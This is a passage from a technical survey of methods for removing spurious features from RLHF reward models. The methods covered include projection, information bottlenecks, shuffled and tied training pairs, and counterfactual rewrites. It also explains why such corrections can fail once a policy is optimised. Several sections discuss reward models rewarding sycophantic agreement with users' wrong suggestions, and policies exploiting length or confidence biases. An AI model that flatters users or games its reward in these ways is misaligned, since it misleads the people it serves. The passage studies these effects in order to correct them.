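| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

DeBERTa's drop in accuracy is a success in this test, because its earlier accuracy came from favoring length. For the newer models, projection mostly undid a bias against long answers. It also slightly raised the correlation between Skywork-Llama's scores and length on RewardBench 2, from 0.27 to 0.31. That is a worse result for a developer who wants scores to be independent of length, but we would expect it from reducing an edit's effect on the score when the original bias was against length.

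For hedging, the projection removed the fixed penalty but left the useful part of the effect, which depends on whether the reward model can identify the correct answer. Before the projection, Skywork-Llama preferred the direct version of a correct answer on nearly all questions in one general-knowledge set. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version on 74% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 23% of those it had ranked wrongly.

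Projection did not work for flattery. Fein and colleagues could not use it to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. They conclude that agreement and useful signals share a direction in the representation.

The question about Australia's capital shows why this matters. There, truth added 1.25 points to an answer's lead and agreement with the user added 0.75. Suppose truth shifts the representation along a direction $t$ and agreement along a direction $a$, both of length 1. Projecting out $a$ removes the contribution of agreement and changes that of truth to

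$$1.25-0.75\,(a\cdot t).$$

Truth adds its full 1.25 points if the two directions are perpendicular, but only 0.65 if $a\cdot t$ is 0.8. In the second case, when the user correctly suggests Canberra, that answer's lead falls from 2 points to 0.65, and other errors in the score can more easily reverse it.

Length and hedging are easier to isolate than agreement. Their paired texts give the same answer to the same question, so whatever the representation contains about truth largely cancels when we subtract the averages. Agreement is a relation between the user's opinion and the answer, and answers that agree with the user are often true.

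Whether projection works also depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence, which was labeled "low", "medium" or "high". This raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama. Removing only half of each component left Skywork-Llama's correlation unchanged. Its preference for confident labels evidently contained some information about correctness.

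Correcting for several features together reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-N tests with newly fitted directions, the average size of the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, which was better than Fein and colleagues' result with the regression method. The idea came from research on how networks represent concepts rather than from a definition of invariance, though we can add the statistical condition afterwards.

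### Keeping only what predicts the label

All these corrections require the developer to name the feature. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids that requirement by applying the information bottleneck to a reward model. It scores each answer from a noisy, compressed representation trained to predict the rater's choice. The method comes directly from the definition of a minimal sufficient representation. But because the representation is trained to predict the rater's choice, heavy compression may still discard information about an answer's accuracy before information about its length.

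*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends InfoRM by splitting the representation in two. The "causal" part determines the reward, and compression limits how much information it holds. The "non-causal" part is supposed to collect irrelevant properties such as length. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so neither can be empty. A separate predictor is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the predictor fail.

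If longer answers usually win, this training puts length in the part of the representation that determines the reward. The predictor could use length to guess the winner, so training removes length from the non-causal part, but the decoder still needs it for the reconstruction and can only get it from the other part. The non-causal part can keep only features that do not predict the label, which a well-trained reward model has little reason to use anyway. The paper describes the causal part as sufficient for predicting the reward and takes the word "causal" from a diagram, but the training data contain no information about causes beyond the labels.

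The new method still improved accuracy in experiments. Average accuracy on new kinds of mathematics problems rose from 83.0% to 85.6%, and the policy trained with the method got 91.8% of grade-school problems right, compared with 85.5% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training answers, then tested the reward models on pairs in which chosen and rejected answers had the phrase equally often. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, InfoRM lost 4.0 and the new method lost 1.7.

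The objective does not explain this robustness. If the phrase was added independently to each answer, it appeared in exactly one of the two answers in 68% of training pairs, and that answer won 94% of the time. The phrase therefore carried almost half a bit of information about the label. A representation sufficient for the training labels would have to keep that information, and the reward model would then do badly on the test. The method must have succeeded because its representation was not sufficient. Compression may have happened to remove the phrase, but a developer cannot count on that. In the same study, a policy trained with InfoRM fell from 80.4% to 71.0% on the grade-school problems.

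### Recovering hidden variables

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove two theorems guaranteeing that a method removes the spurious features and keeps the rest. They assume that hidden variables $Z$ generate each prompt and response. They aim to recover the non-spurious variables up to a reversible transformation, which neither loses nor adds information.

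In the first theorem, the developer can observe the spurious feature $S$, such as length. The non-spurious variables $Z_C$ are by definition all those independent of $S$. The theorem has two main assumptions.

- The text determines the hidden variables exactly, and they determine the text.
- Any event that involves the remaining variables must change in probability for some pair of values of $S$.

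Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of text and feature with the same structure recovers $Z_C$.

Real text is unlikely to meet the first assumption. Text is discrete, so the continuous hidden variables used in the practical method cannot correspond to it one to one. The definition of $Z_C$ is a more basic problem. In the earlier example of well-informed writers, accuracy is correlated with length and so counts as spurious, which means the theorem would guarantee a representation without it. In statistical terms, $Z_C$ is ancillary for length, but that does not make it what a reward model needs to judge quality.

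The second theorem does not require measuring the spurious feature, but it relies on differences between raters. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and the weights must vary enough between raters to distinguish all the variables. The theorem then recovers the variables that all raters share. These are exactly the non-spurious variables only if every rater uses all the non-spurious variables and no spurious variable influences every rater.

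If one rater likes length, another likes jargon and a third likes neither, the shared variables exclude both tastes, but they keep length if all three raters like it. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious factor common to all raters would be indistinguishable from a true one. Length is a likely example, so the guarantee may fail for the bias that developers most often want to remove. Ordinary preference data cause a further problem, because many raters contribute too few judgements to estimate their individual weights, and some will overlook factors that others use.

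Ng and colleagues based their method on the first theorem. An encoder turns each text into spurious and non-spurious variables, a decoder reconstructs the text, and a reward model learns from the non-spurious variables alone. The theorem requires no separate independence penalty when data are unlimited, but they found that adding one helped with limited samples, so in practice the method also relies on the kind of penalty that Wang and colleagues use.

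In a test that varied how often the phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared, the method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for the ordinary reward model and 54% for the method by Wang and colleagues. The experiments used the small language models BERT and GPT-2 and did not test the second theorem.

### Separating what depends on the prompt

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask how much of a reward depends on the prompt, instead of naming a particular feature. They took a public reward model and replaced the prompts in its training data with unrelated ones. The score differences between responses stayed centred on their original values, so they depended largely on the responses alone.

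They divide the difference in score between two responses into a prompt-free part, $\Delta r_2$, and a prompt-related part, $\Delta r_1$. The prompt-free part is the same for every prompt. To find it, they consider the prompts $x'$ that could have led to both responses and choose $\Delta r_2$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x',y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

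The prompt-related part then favors neither response on average. Suppose a long answer leads a short one by 3 points when the prompt asks for detail and trails by 1 point when it asks for brevity, and the two prompts are equally likely. The equation gives the long answer a prompt-free lead of 1 point, with prompt-related parts of +2 and −2. This split removes a fixed bonus for length but keeps the part of length's effect that depends on the prompt, which a reward model needs to follow such requests. Corrections that make the score independent of length within each prompt would remove both.

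One of the paper's theorems shows that any bounded reward model can be divided into prompt-free and prompt-related parts, and that this division is optimal under conditions on mutual information. These require the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the prompt-free one. Text easily meets the conditions, but only because the theorem does not mention quality or spurious features. A prompt-free preference can be sound, since an incoherent answer is bad whatever the prompt.

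The average over prompts is also hard to interpret for specific answers. The formula weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced both responses. For two detailed answers about Australia's capital, nearly all the weight may fall on the original question. The equation then assigns the whole score difference to the prompt-free part, including any advantage from answering the question correctly.

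Mao and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the reward into a sum may not suit every reward model, so they do not use the prompt-related part as a score. They use the prompt-free part to choose which comparisons to train on next. At each step, the reward model trains on pairs where the chosen response's prompt-free reward is only slightly higher than the rejected response's, or lower. The other pairs return to the pool, where they can be considered again a limited number of times. The split comes from the information-theoretic definition, but this training rule is a separate heuristic.

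When the longer response won 80% of the training pairs, the rule raised a small reward model's average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%. With a larger model and ordinary data, it raised the average from 72% to 82%. Liu and colleagues' method, which adds new training pairs instead of selecting among existing ones, reached 77%.

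## Training on pairs of equal quality and on mismatched prompts

A developer can also change the training data instead of the score, so that a spurious feature no longer helps predict the label. Liu and colleagues did this by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. Later methods train on ties, or on pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one aspect of an answer.

### Shuffling answers between prompts

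Liu and colleagues use a causal diagram with two possible influences on the rater's choice $C$. The contextual signal $S$ is how much better one response meets the prompt than the other, while the artifact $A$ depends only on the responses. They aim to train a reward model that uses only $S$.

The method combines a prompt's two responses with the four responses from two other prompts, drawn at random. These six responses make fifteen pairs. One is the original comparison, and two rules label the other fourteen.

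- If only one response belongs to the prompt, that response wins (eight pairs).
- If neither does, the pair is a tie, and the model should give each response a 50% chance (six pairs).

The first rule applies even to the response that the rater rejected, on the assumption that it was still an acceptable answer.

In the eight pairs with a winner, each of the prompt's own responses is paired with each of the four responses to other prompts. Responses that raters originally chose and responses that they rejected are therefore equally common among the winners and the losers, and so is any property of a response that doesn't depend on the prompt. A reward model that only counts words gets about half of these pairs right. In statistical terms, length is ancillary for the label in these pairs, as is every other artifact, known or unknown. Ancillarity is an interpretation here, since the paper argues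 from the diagram and does not mention it.

Most of the added pairs were easy, so the researchers scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The resulting training set had 2.4 million comparisons, including the original 700,000. The longer response won about 60% of the original comparisons, but in the new training set, chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones, probably because the filter keeps pairs on which the ordinary model's shortcuts failed.

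The resulting model, RRM, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers then used DPO to train policies on responses that each reward model had ranked. The table gives the policies' win rates against GPT-4, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
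|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without the added ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

These results come from a 9-billion-parameter model in 2024, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The raw win rate rose by only two points, so most of the improvement was in winning about as often with answers that were 29% shorter. The ties contributed almost nothing, so nearly all the gain must have come from pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one.

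### What the shuffled pairs can and cannot remove

Proposition 3.2 in the paper states that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal effect of the artifact on the label. The proof relies on two conditions that should hold if raters ignore the artifact:

$$A \perp C \mid (Y_1,Y_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \perp C \mid S.$$

The condition on the left always holds when $A$ is a function of the two responses. Given both texts, the difference in length is a fixed number, and a fixed number is independent of everything. According to the proof, an effect of the artifact would contradict the condition, but the condition would hold even if raters chose purely by length. It could fail only if the artifact included some randomness of its own. Liu and colleagues add a noise term to $A$ in an earlier proof, but the length of a text has no such noise.

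The condition on the right does restrict the data, since it requires that the label not depend on the artifact among comparisons with the same contextual signal. If raters reward length, the original comparisons violate this condition, and they are still in the training set. The added pairs weaken the association between length and the label but don't remove it.

A flexible reward model could even fit all the data and keep the bias. Let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if the response addresses the prompt and 0 if it does not, and take

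$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\,\big(10 + q(x,y) + 0.005\,L(y)\big).$$

Two irrelevant answers both score zero, so the model correctly treats them as tied. A relevant answer beats an irrelevant one by about ten points. When both answers are relevant, the model still gives a full point for 200 extra words, just as the raters do. RRM's policies did write shorter answers, so the trained network evidently applied some of what it learned from irrelevant answers to relevant ones, although nothing in the training loss required this.

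Flattery is harder to remove with this method. The phrase "You are right" is an artifact, and shuffling makes it useless for predicting which answer is preferred. But agreement depends on the user's opinion, so it belongs to the contextual signal, which the method is designed to keep. The shuffled pairs might even strengthen the preference for agreement, because the answer written for the prompt is always labeled as better, and it is more likely to repeat the user's opinion than an answer written for a different prompt.

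### Why balanced labels shrink a spurious weight

The ties that Moya and colleagues propose are pairs of equally good answers to the same prompt. A coin flip decides which answer counts as chosen, and the pair enters training as an ordinary comparison. If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the expected loss and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = \tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac12\tanh(m/2).$$

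Suppose the model scores the longer of two equally good answers 2 points higher, and a coin flip decides which is labeled better. If the coin picks the longer answer, the loss is 0.13, which is 0.57 lower than if the scores were equal. If it picks the shorter one, the loss is 2.13, which is 1.43 higher. Because the loss is convex, a score gap always raises the loss more when the label contradicts it than it lowers the loss when the label agrees, and with balanced labels each happens half the time. The expected loss is therefore lowest at $m=0$, so ties by themselves can push a preference for length toward zero but cannot turn it into an aversion.

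For a score that is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$ times the difference in that feature. If the two answers match in their causal features, the weights on those features have zero slope, and only the spurious weights shrink. If a score were equal for both answers in every tie, then within a prompt it would depend on an answer only through its quality. Such a score would satisfy separation and compress the answer as much as sufficiency for quality allows, though Moya and colleagues do not describe their method in these terms.

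The ordinary comparisons push back, so the spurious weights end up smaller but not zero. Let $t$ be the share of ties in the training data, and suppose that differences in each spurious feature have variance $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in ties. In the straight-line approximation and under a further regularity condition, Moya and colleagues prove that the size of the spurious weights falls to at most a fraction

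$$\frac{(1-t)\,\lambda_0}{(1-t)\,\lambda_0 + t\,\sigma^2}$$

of its former value. If $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, this fraction is 64% with one tie in ten pairs, 32% with three in ten, and 17% with equal numbers.

The two responses in a tied pair must match in their causal features, and equal quality does not guarantee that they do. The reward model discussed earlier had only an imperfect reading of quality, $c$, and used length, $L$, as further evidence. The table shows, in the same approximation, how that model changes when a quarter of the training pairs are ties. "Found" ties are ordinary pairs that happen to have equal true quality. "Edited" ties keep $c$ the same and change only the length, by enough to triple the usual variance of the length difference.

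| Training data | Weight on $c$ | Weight on $L$ | Accuracy, lengths as in training | Accuracy, lengths unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.26 | 0.59 | 83% | 62% |
| With found ties | 0.24 | 0.54 | 83% | 62% |
| With edited ties | 0.40 | 0.24 | 80% | 73% |

Found ties shrink the weights on $c$ and length by 8% each and leave every ranking unchanged, which affects a policy no more than a slightly heavier KL penalty would. When two answers are equally good, any difference in reward due to $c$ is an error, just as one due to length is, so these ties reduce both weights. Edited ties cut the weight on length by 60%. The weight on $c$ then rises, because the model still has to fit the ordinary comparisons and can rely less on length to do so.

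If raters reward length and the model can measure quality accurately, training on equal-quality pairs found in the data helps, because the two answers in each pair then differ only in spurious features.

Ties can also address flattery in some cases. Suppose a user asks for an Australian city with more than a million people and suggests Perth. "Perth" and "Adelaide" are both correct, but only "Perth" agrees with the user, so balanced labels on this pair discourage the reward model from giving a bonus for agreement. When the user's suggestion is wrong, the answer that agrees is worse, so the pair is not a tie and training needs a comparison that labels the correct answer as better.

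### Simulated data and hotels

Moya and colleagues tested the method on the neural network whose accuracy under reversed correlations had stayed at about 25% no matter how much data they added. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, that accuracy rose to about 70% with large training sets, while accuracy on the original distribution held steady. With small training sets, the ties made little visible difference because ordinary estimation error dominated. According to the listed settings, the causal signals stayed the same within each tie and the spurious ones were flipped, as in the edited ties above.

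They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, chain tier, lobby size and similar details did not, but they were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the 5,000 training comparisons. Ties, in which the two hotels were nearly equal in quality, made up 30% of the data. In the "informative" ties, the irrelevant details of the two hotels were at opposite extremes. In the other ties, these details followed quality as usual, so they barely differed between the hotels.

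| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With other ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The gain under reversed correlations is large, and a small share of ties was enough for just over half of it. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties added 11.4 points, and raising the share to 50% added another 10.9.

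A model that ignored the irrelevant details should be about equally accurate in all three columns. The model trained on informative ties was more accurate when the correlation was reversed than when there was none, so it probably still used those details in some way. High accuracy under a reversed correlation also doesn't show that a model ignores them, because a model that had learned to give large lobbies lower scores would do well on that test.

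### Choosing which ties to use

A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect, because $\tanh(m/2)$ is then zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked how to choose a small set of ties that does most of the work. They measure reliance on spurious features by the average squared contribution of those features to the score difference. A tie's influence is the rate at which this quantity falls when the tie enters training with a small weight. In a linear model it is proportional to

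$$\tanh(m/2) \times a.$$

The factor $a$ measures whether the tie pushes the weights in a direction that reduces overall reliance, once the ordinary comparisons have readjusted the other weights. It can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model rewards length strongly and jargon weakly. A tie between a long, plain answer and a short one full of jargon lowers the weight on length but raises the weight on jargon, which could increase overall reliance.

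Calculating $a$ requires the curvature of the training loss and a way to measure spurious reliance. The difference $m$ is much easier to compute, since the developer only has to score both answers. If the spurious differences among ties are normally distributed and vary together as they do in ordinary pairs, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a 2-point difference then has 3.3 times the expected influence of one with a 1-point difference and 12 times that of one with a half-point difference. A large difference produces a stronger push and is also a sign that the two answers differ in something the model relies on heavily.

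The researchers compared ties with the largest score differences with ties picked at random from the same pool. All the results in the table are for reversed correlations. In the emoji task, one of two responses to a risky request was safe, and the safe response usually contained more of a particular emoji.

| Task | Ties chosen by score difference | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
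| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Emojis | 500 | 750 |

On a new version of the hotel task, the language model was right 30.5% of the time without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 selected ones. It also improved when the irrelevant details were uncorrelated with quality, from 85.7% with random ties to 92.9% with selected ones, so it had not simply reversed the shortcut. Selecting ties by score difference worked about as well on hotels as calculating their influence, which takes more compute, and it worked better on emojis. Because the shortcut works on the emoji training distribution, giving it up lowered accuracy there, from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties.

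A developer with a finished model might prefer to continue training it on ties. On the hotel task, doing this with all 2,000 ties raised accuracy without the correlation from 73.4% to 86.9%, but it also raised the average squared score difference between hotels that differed only in irrelevant details from 27.4 to 32.8. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would have seemed mostly fixed. Starting again from the base model with the same data gave an accuracy of 95.8% and an average squared difference of 0.48.

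Selection reduces only the training computation, since someone must still build the whole pool first. It also makes mistakes in the pool more harmful. In these experiments the ties were equal by construction or very nearly equal. But suppose 5% of a pool of 2,000 supposed ties were unequal, and the model correctly gave the better answers much higher scores. The 100 pairs with the largest score differences might then be the 100 mistakes, and training on them would teach the model to ignore quality.

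### Changing one aspect of quality

The CROME method, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trains on both ties and pairs that differ in quality. For the pairs that differ, a large language model lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as factuality or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the better version is labeled as preferred. For ties, CROME attaches an unrelated question to two answers, as RRM does. The table compares the three approaches on RewardBench, all with the same 9-billion-parameter base model.

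| Reward model | Average | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

CROME was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant code added. When CROME and RRM each picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, with ties in the rest.

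Some of this improvement may have little to do with spurious features. The rewritten pairs contain some of the large model's knowledge of what makes an answer safe or correct, which the original comparisons may not have contained. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, doing the rewriting, CROME still beat RRM, but its lead on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

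They also compared different kinds of tie. One alternative rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in content but not in style. This comes close to the ties of Moya and colleagues, unlike pairs with an unrelated question, whose answers generally differ in substance as well as style. The content-matched ties did best on altered texts, and the ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. This makes sense if content-matched ties teach a model to ignore style and unrelated questions teach it to take the question into account. Every variant with ties did better than the rewritten pairs alone.

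*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses counterfactual augmentation to add pairs in which the answer with more of an unwanted feature, such as jargon or vagueness, always loses. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced how often the reward model disagreed with people, on average, from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. The pairs discourage the feature more strongly than ties would, because every label counts against it. But the loss on a pair with a fixed winner keeps falling as the score difference grows, so there is no natural stopping point. With too many such pairs, a model could learn to penalise jargon even in an answer to a specialist who needs it.

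### Who decides that two answers are equal?

The main objection to tie training is that someone must know which answers are equally good, and a person who could judge that reliably would have less need of a correction. Ties from the same raters whose preferences need correcting would preserve their bias. Suppose these raters value 200 extra words as much as one point of quality. If they call two answers equal and one is 200 words longer, the shorter one is actually a point better. Balanced labels then train the model to score the two equally, which it can do by adding a bonus of 0.005 points per word. A model that scored only quality would rank the pair correctly but incur a higher loss.

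Moya and colleagues reply that near-ties are enough, provided that the answers differ much less in quality than in spurious features. In one simulation, they gave tied pairs small random differences in the causal features, with a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious ones. The spurious weights still shrank about as much as the theory predicts. But the causal differences were independent of the spurious ones, so the simulation does not cover a judge who likes length and whose errors are therefore correlated with it. Moya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for imperfect ties and describe how much mismatch is tolerable as an open question.

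Moya, Matlia and colleagues also argue that a developer need not name the spurious feature, as long as it varies across the ties. The slope of the loss supports this, since it acts on every feature that differs between tied answers. However, the example with found ties shows that variation may not be enough when the model measures quality imperfectly. To cover features that nobody has listed, they suggest pairing answers from different prompts, as RRM does. But they acknowledge that their theory does not apply to such pairs, and that how to build useful ties for an unknown feature remains an open question.

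Equal quality is easier to establish when a program can check the answer. Two solutions that reach the same correct result, or two programs that pass the same tests, are equal in correctness however much they differ in length, comments or tone. A program can't check an explanation of a tenancy agreement in this way, so the developer would need judges who are less influenced by length than the people who supplied the original labels.

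## Why a correction that passes a test can fail once a policy is optimised

Whether a score is independent of length, and whether length is ancillary for quality, both depend on which answers we look at. Suppose half of a language model's answers are good and, independently, half are long. A system gives each answer one point for being good and one for being long, and rejects those that score zero. Every short answer that remains is good, but only half of the long ones are, so after the selection length carries information about quality.

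Optimising a policy is this kind of selection, because the optimal policy reweights the starting policy's answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilting of the starting policy, which makes evaluating a trained policy a weighted prediction problem on the starting policy's answers. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly all answers and wrong on the few that dominate after training. The optimised policy's answers form the policy-induced distribution, as opposed to the audit distribution on which developers test the reward model.

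Independence does offer real protection, but only under strict conditions. If the score is independent of length among the starting policy's answers to a prompt, then for any function $h$ of length

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h(L)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[h(L)\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h(L)],$$

so optimal training leaves the distribution of length exactly as it was. Tests of a correction rarely establish this much. They often use answers from other language models, pool different prompts, or check only averages and correlations. Equal averages are not enough, because a policy can concentrate on a few very high-scoring answers, as it did in the earlier example of agreement with the user.

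### Setting a coefficient to zero

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when a developer removes one feature from a score. The developer lists some features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as length and stated confidence, and finds the weights $g_1,\dots,g_K$ for which $\sum_j g_j\phi_j$ comes closest to the score, in average squared error on the audit distribution. The weight $g_j$ is the score's linear reliance on feature $j$. The standard correction for feature $i$ subtracts its term:

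$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

If we refit the weights on the same data, the weight on feature $i$ is zero and the others are unchanged. A developer who checks the correction on the data used to calculate it will therefore always find that it worked.

A weight of zero does not mean that the policy will leave the feature alone. Let $L$ be length and $C$ stated confidence, both measured in standard deviations from their averages among the starting policy's answers. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the score is $L + 0.5\,C$, and $\beta$ is 1. Tilting a normal distribution by a linear score moves its mean and keeps its spread, so the optimised policy has averages of

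$$\mathbb{E}[L] = 1 + 0.5\rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = 0.5 + \rho.$$

Removing length from the score changes these to $0.5\rho$ and $0.5$.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Length before correction | Length after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The correction leaves the reward's weight on confidence unchanged at 0.5. When confident answers tend to be longer, rewarding confidence also increases length, so the corrected policy still writes longer answers than the starting model, although both biases are smaller than before. When confident answers tend to be shorter, perhaps because hedging takes words, the outcome is worse. The original reward pushed confidence up directly and down through length, and the two effects cancelled. The correction removes the effect through length, so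 confidence rises by half a standard deviation.

True quality can change for the same reason. If the score also includes accuracy with a weight of 1, and accuracy has correlation $s$ with length and none with confidence, then removing length changes the policy's average accuracy by $-s$. When $s = 0.3$, average accuracy falls by 0.3 standard deviations because the score no longer rewards length, and longer answers tend to be more accurate. This happens even if adding words to an answer never makes it more accurate.

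### Five outcomes and a sixth problem

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised on the corrected score with the one optimised on the original. They check how average true quality changes, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target changes. They call a feature spurious if expected true quality, given the prompt and the other listed features, does not depend on it.

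| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"Reward bias substitution" covers the two lower cells on the right. Its definition includes a change in either direction, although the name implies that one bias replaces another. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, confidence falls from 1.00 to 0.50. If true quality stayed the same, this would count as neutral substitution, even though the policy had become less biased on both features. A developer therefore needs to know the sign of each change as well as the label.

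The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution used to calculate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues illustrate this with a score that includes the square of length, so the best straight-line weight on length differs between short and long answers. They keep the reward model and starting policy the same and vary the length of the audit answers. With audit answers of the starting policy's average length, the estimated weight is 1.0, and the correction lowers true quality by 0.10. With audit answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated weight is −1.4, and true quality rises by 0.14 because subtracting a negative weight adds a reward for length.

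### What a fixed test can and cannot establish

The first theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length, accuracy adjusted for style, and any combination of them, even if the test has access to true quality. The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one audit set with four starting policies. The reward model's score is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone, and the correction removes length from the score. The features are independent in the audit set. The table shows the changes the correction causes when $\beta$ is 1.

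| Length–confidence correlation in starting policy | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any test on the audit set gives the same result in all four rows, because the set is the same in each. Confidence falls in the two middle rows, but it would rise if the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the rest of the argument would still hold.

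The theorem is unsurprising because the outcome depends on the starting policy, which the test does not take into account. The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the starting policy's distribution of answers. If they are the same, a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight the audit answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $\exp(r'/\beta)$ to get estimates for both optimised policies. Lamparth and colleagues accept this, but warn that the estimates are unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

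Despite the theorem, fixed tests can still be useful for rejecting poor reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the resulting policies' performance under best-of-N selection, and 0.61 under PPO. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that the match between reward model and policy also matters. Reward models built from a different language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but lagged behind in PPO.

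Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, which affect the policy even when every ranking stays the same. Corrections usually change the scale, and can increase it. Suppose the weights on length, confidence and accuracy are 0.5, 1 and 1, and length has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two. Removing length raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2, which weakens the KL penalty by about a fifth relative to the score. A developer could mistake the effects of the weaker penalty for the effects of removing length.

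The second theorem is that measuring true quality and the other spurious features on both optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on those measurements. The theorem is useful in practice as a list of what to measure, but those measurements are hard to make. The developer needs a trustworthy measure of true quality, which the reward model was supposed to provide, though expert judgement may be affordable for a few hundred test answers. The theorem also applies to policies trained with DPO, because the measurements do not require an explicit reward model.

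Above all, both theorems take the list of spurious features as given. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that preference data cannot fully identify it, so a clean result means only that no measured feature changed. The framework also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is doubtful for text, since a ten-word answer cannot contain thirty bullet points. A feature that is partly informative about quality, as length often is, generally does not count as spurious under the definition, so a shift towards it would go unreported.

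The classification also compares averages one feature at a time, so it would miss a policy that moved towards the combinations in the earlier example, long and confident or short and hesitant.

### A length penalty and its side effects

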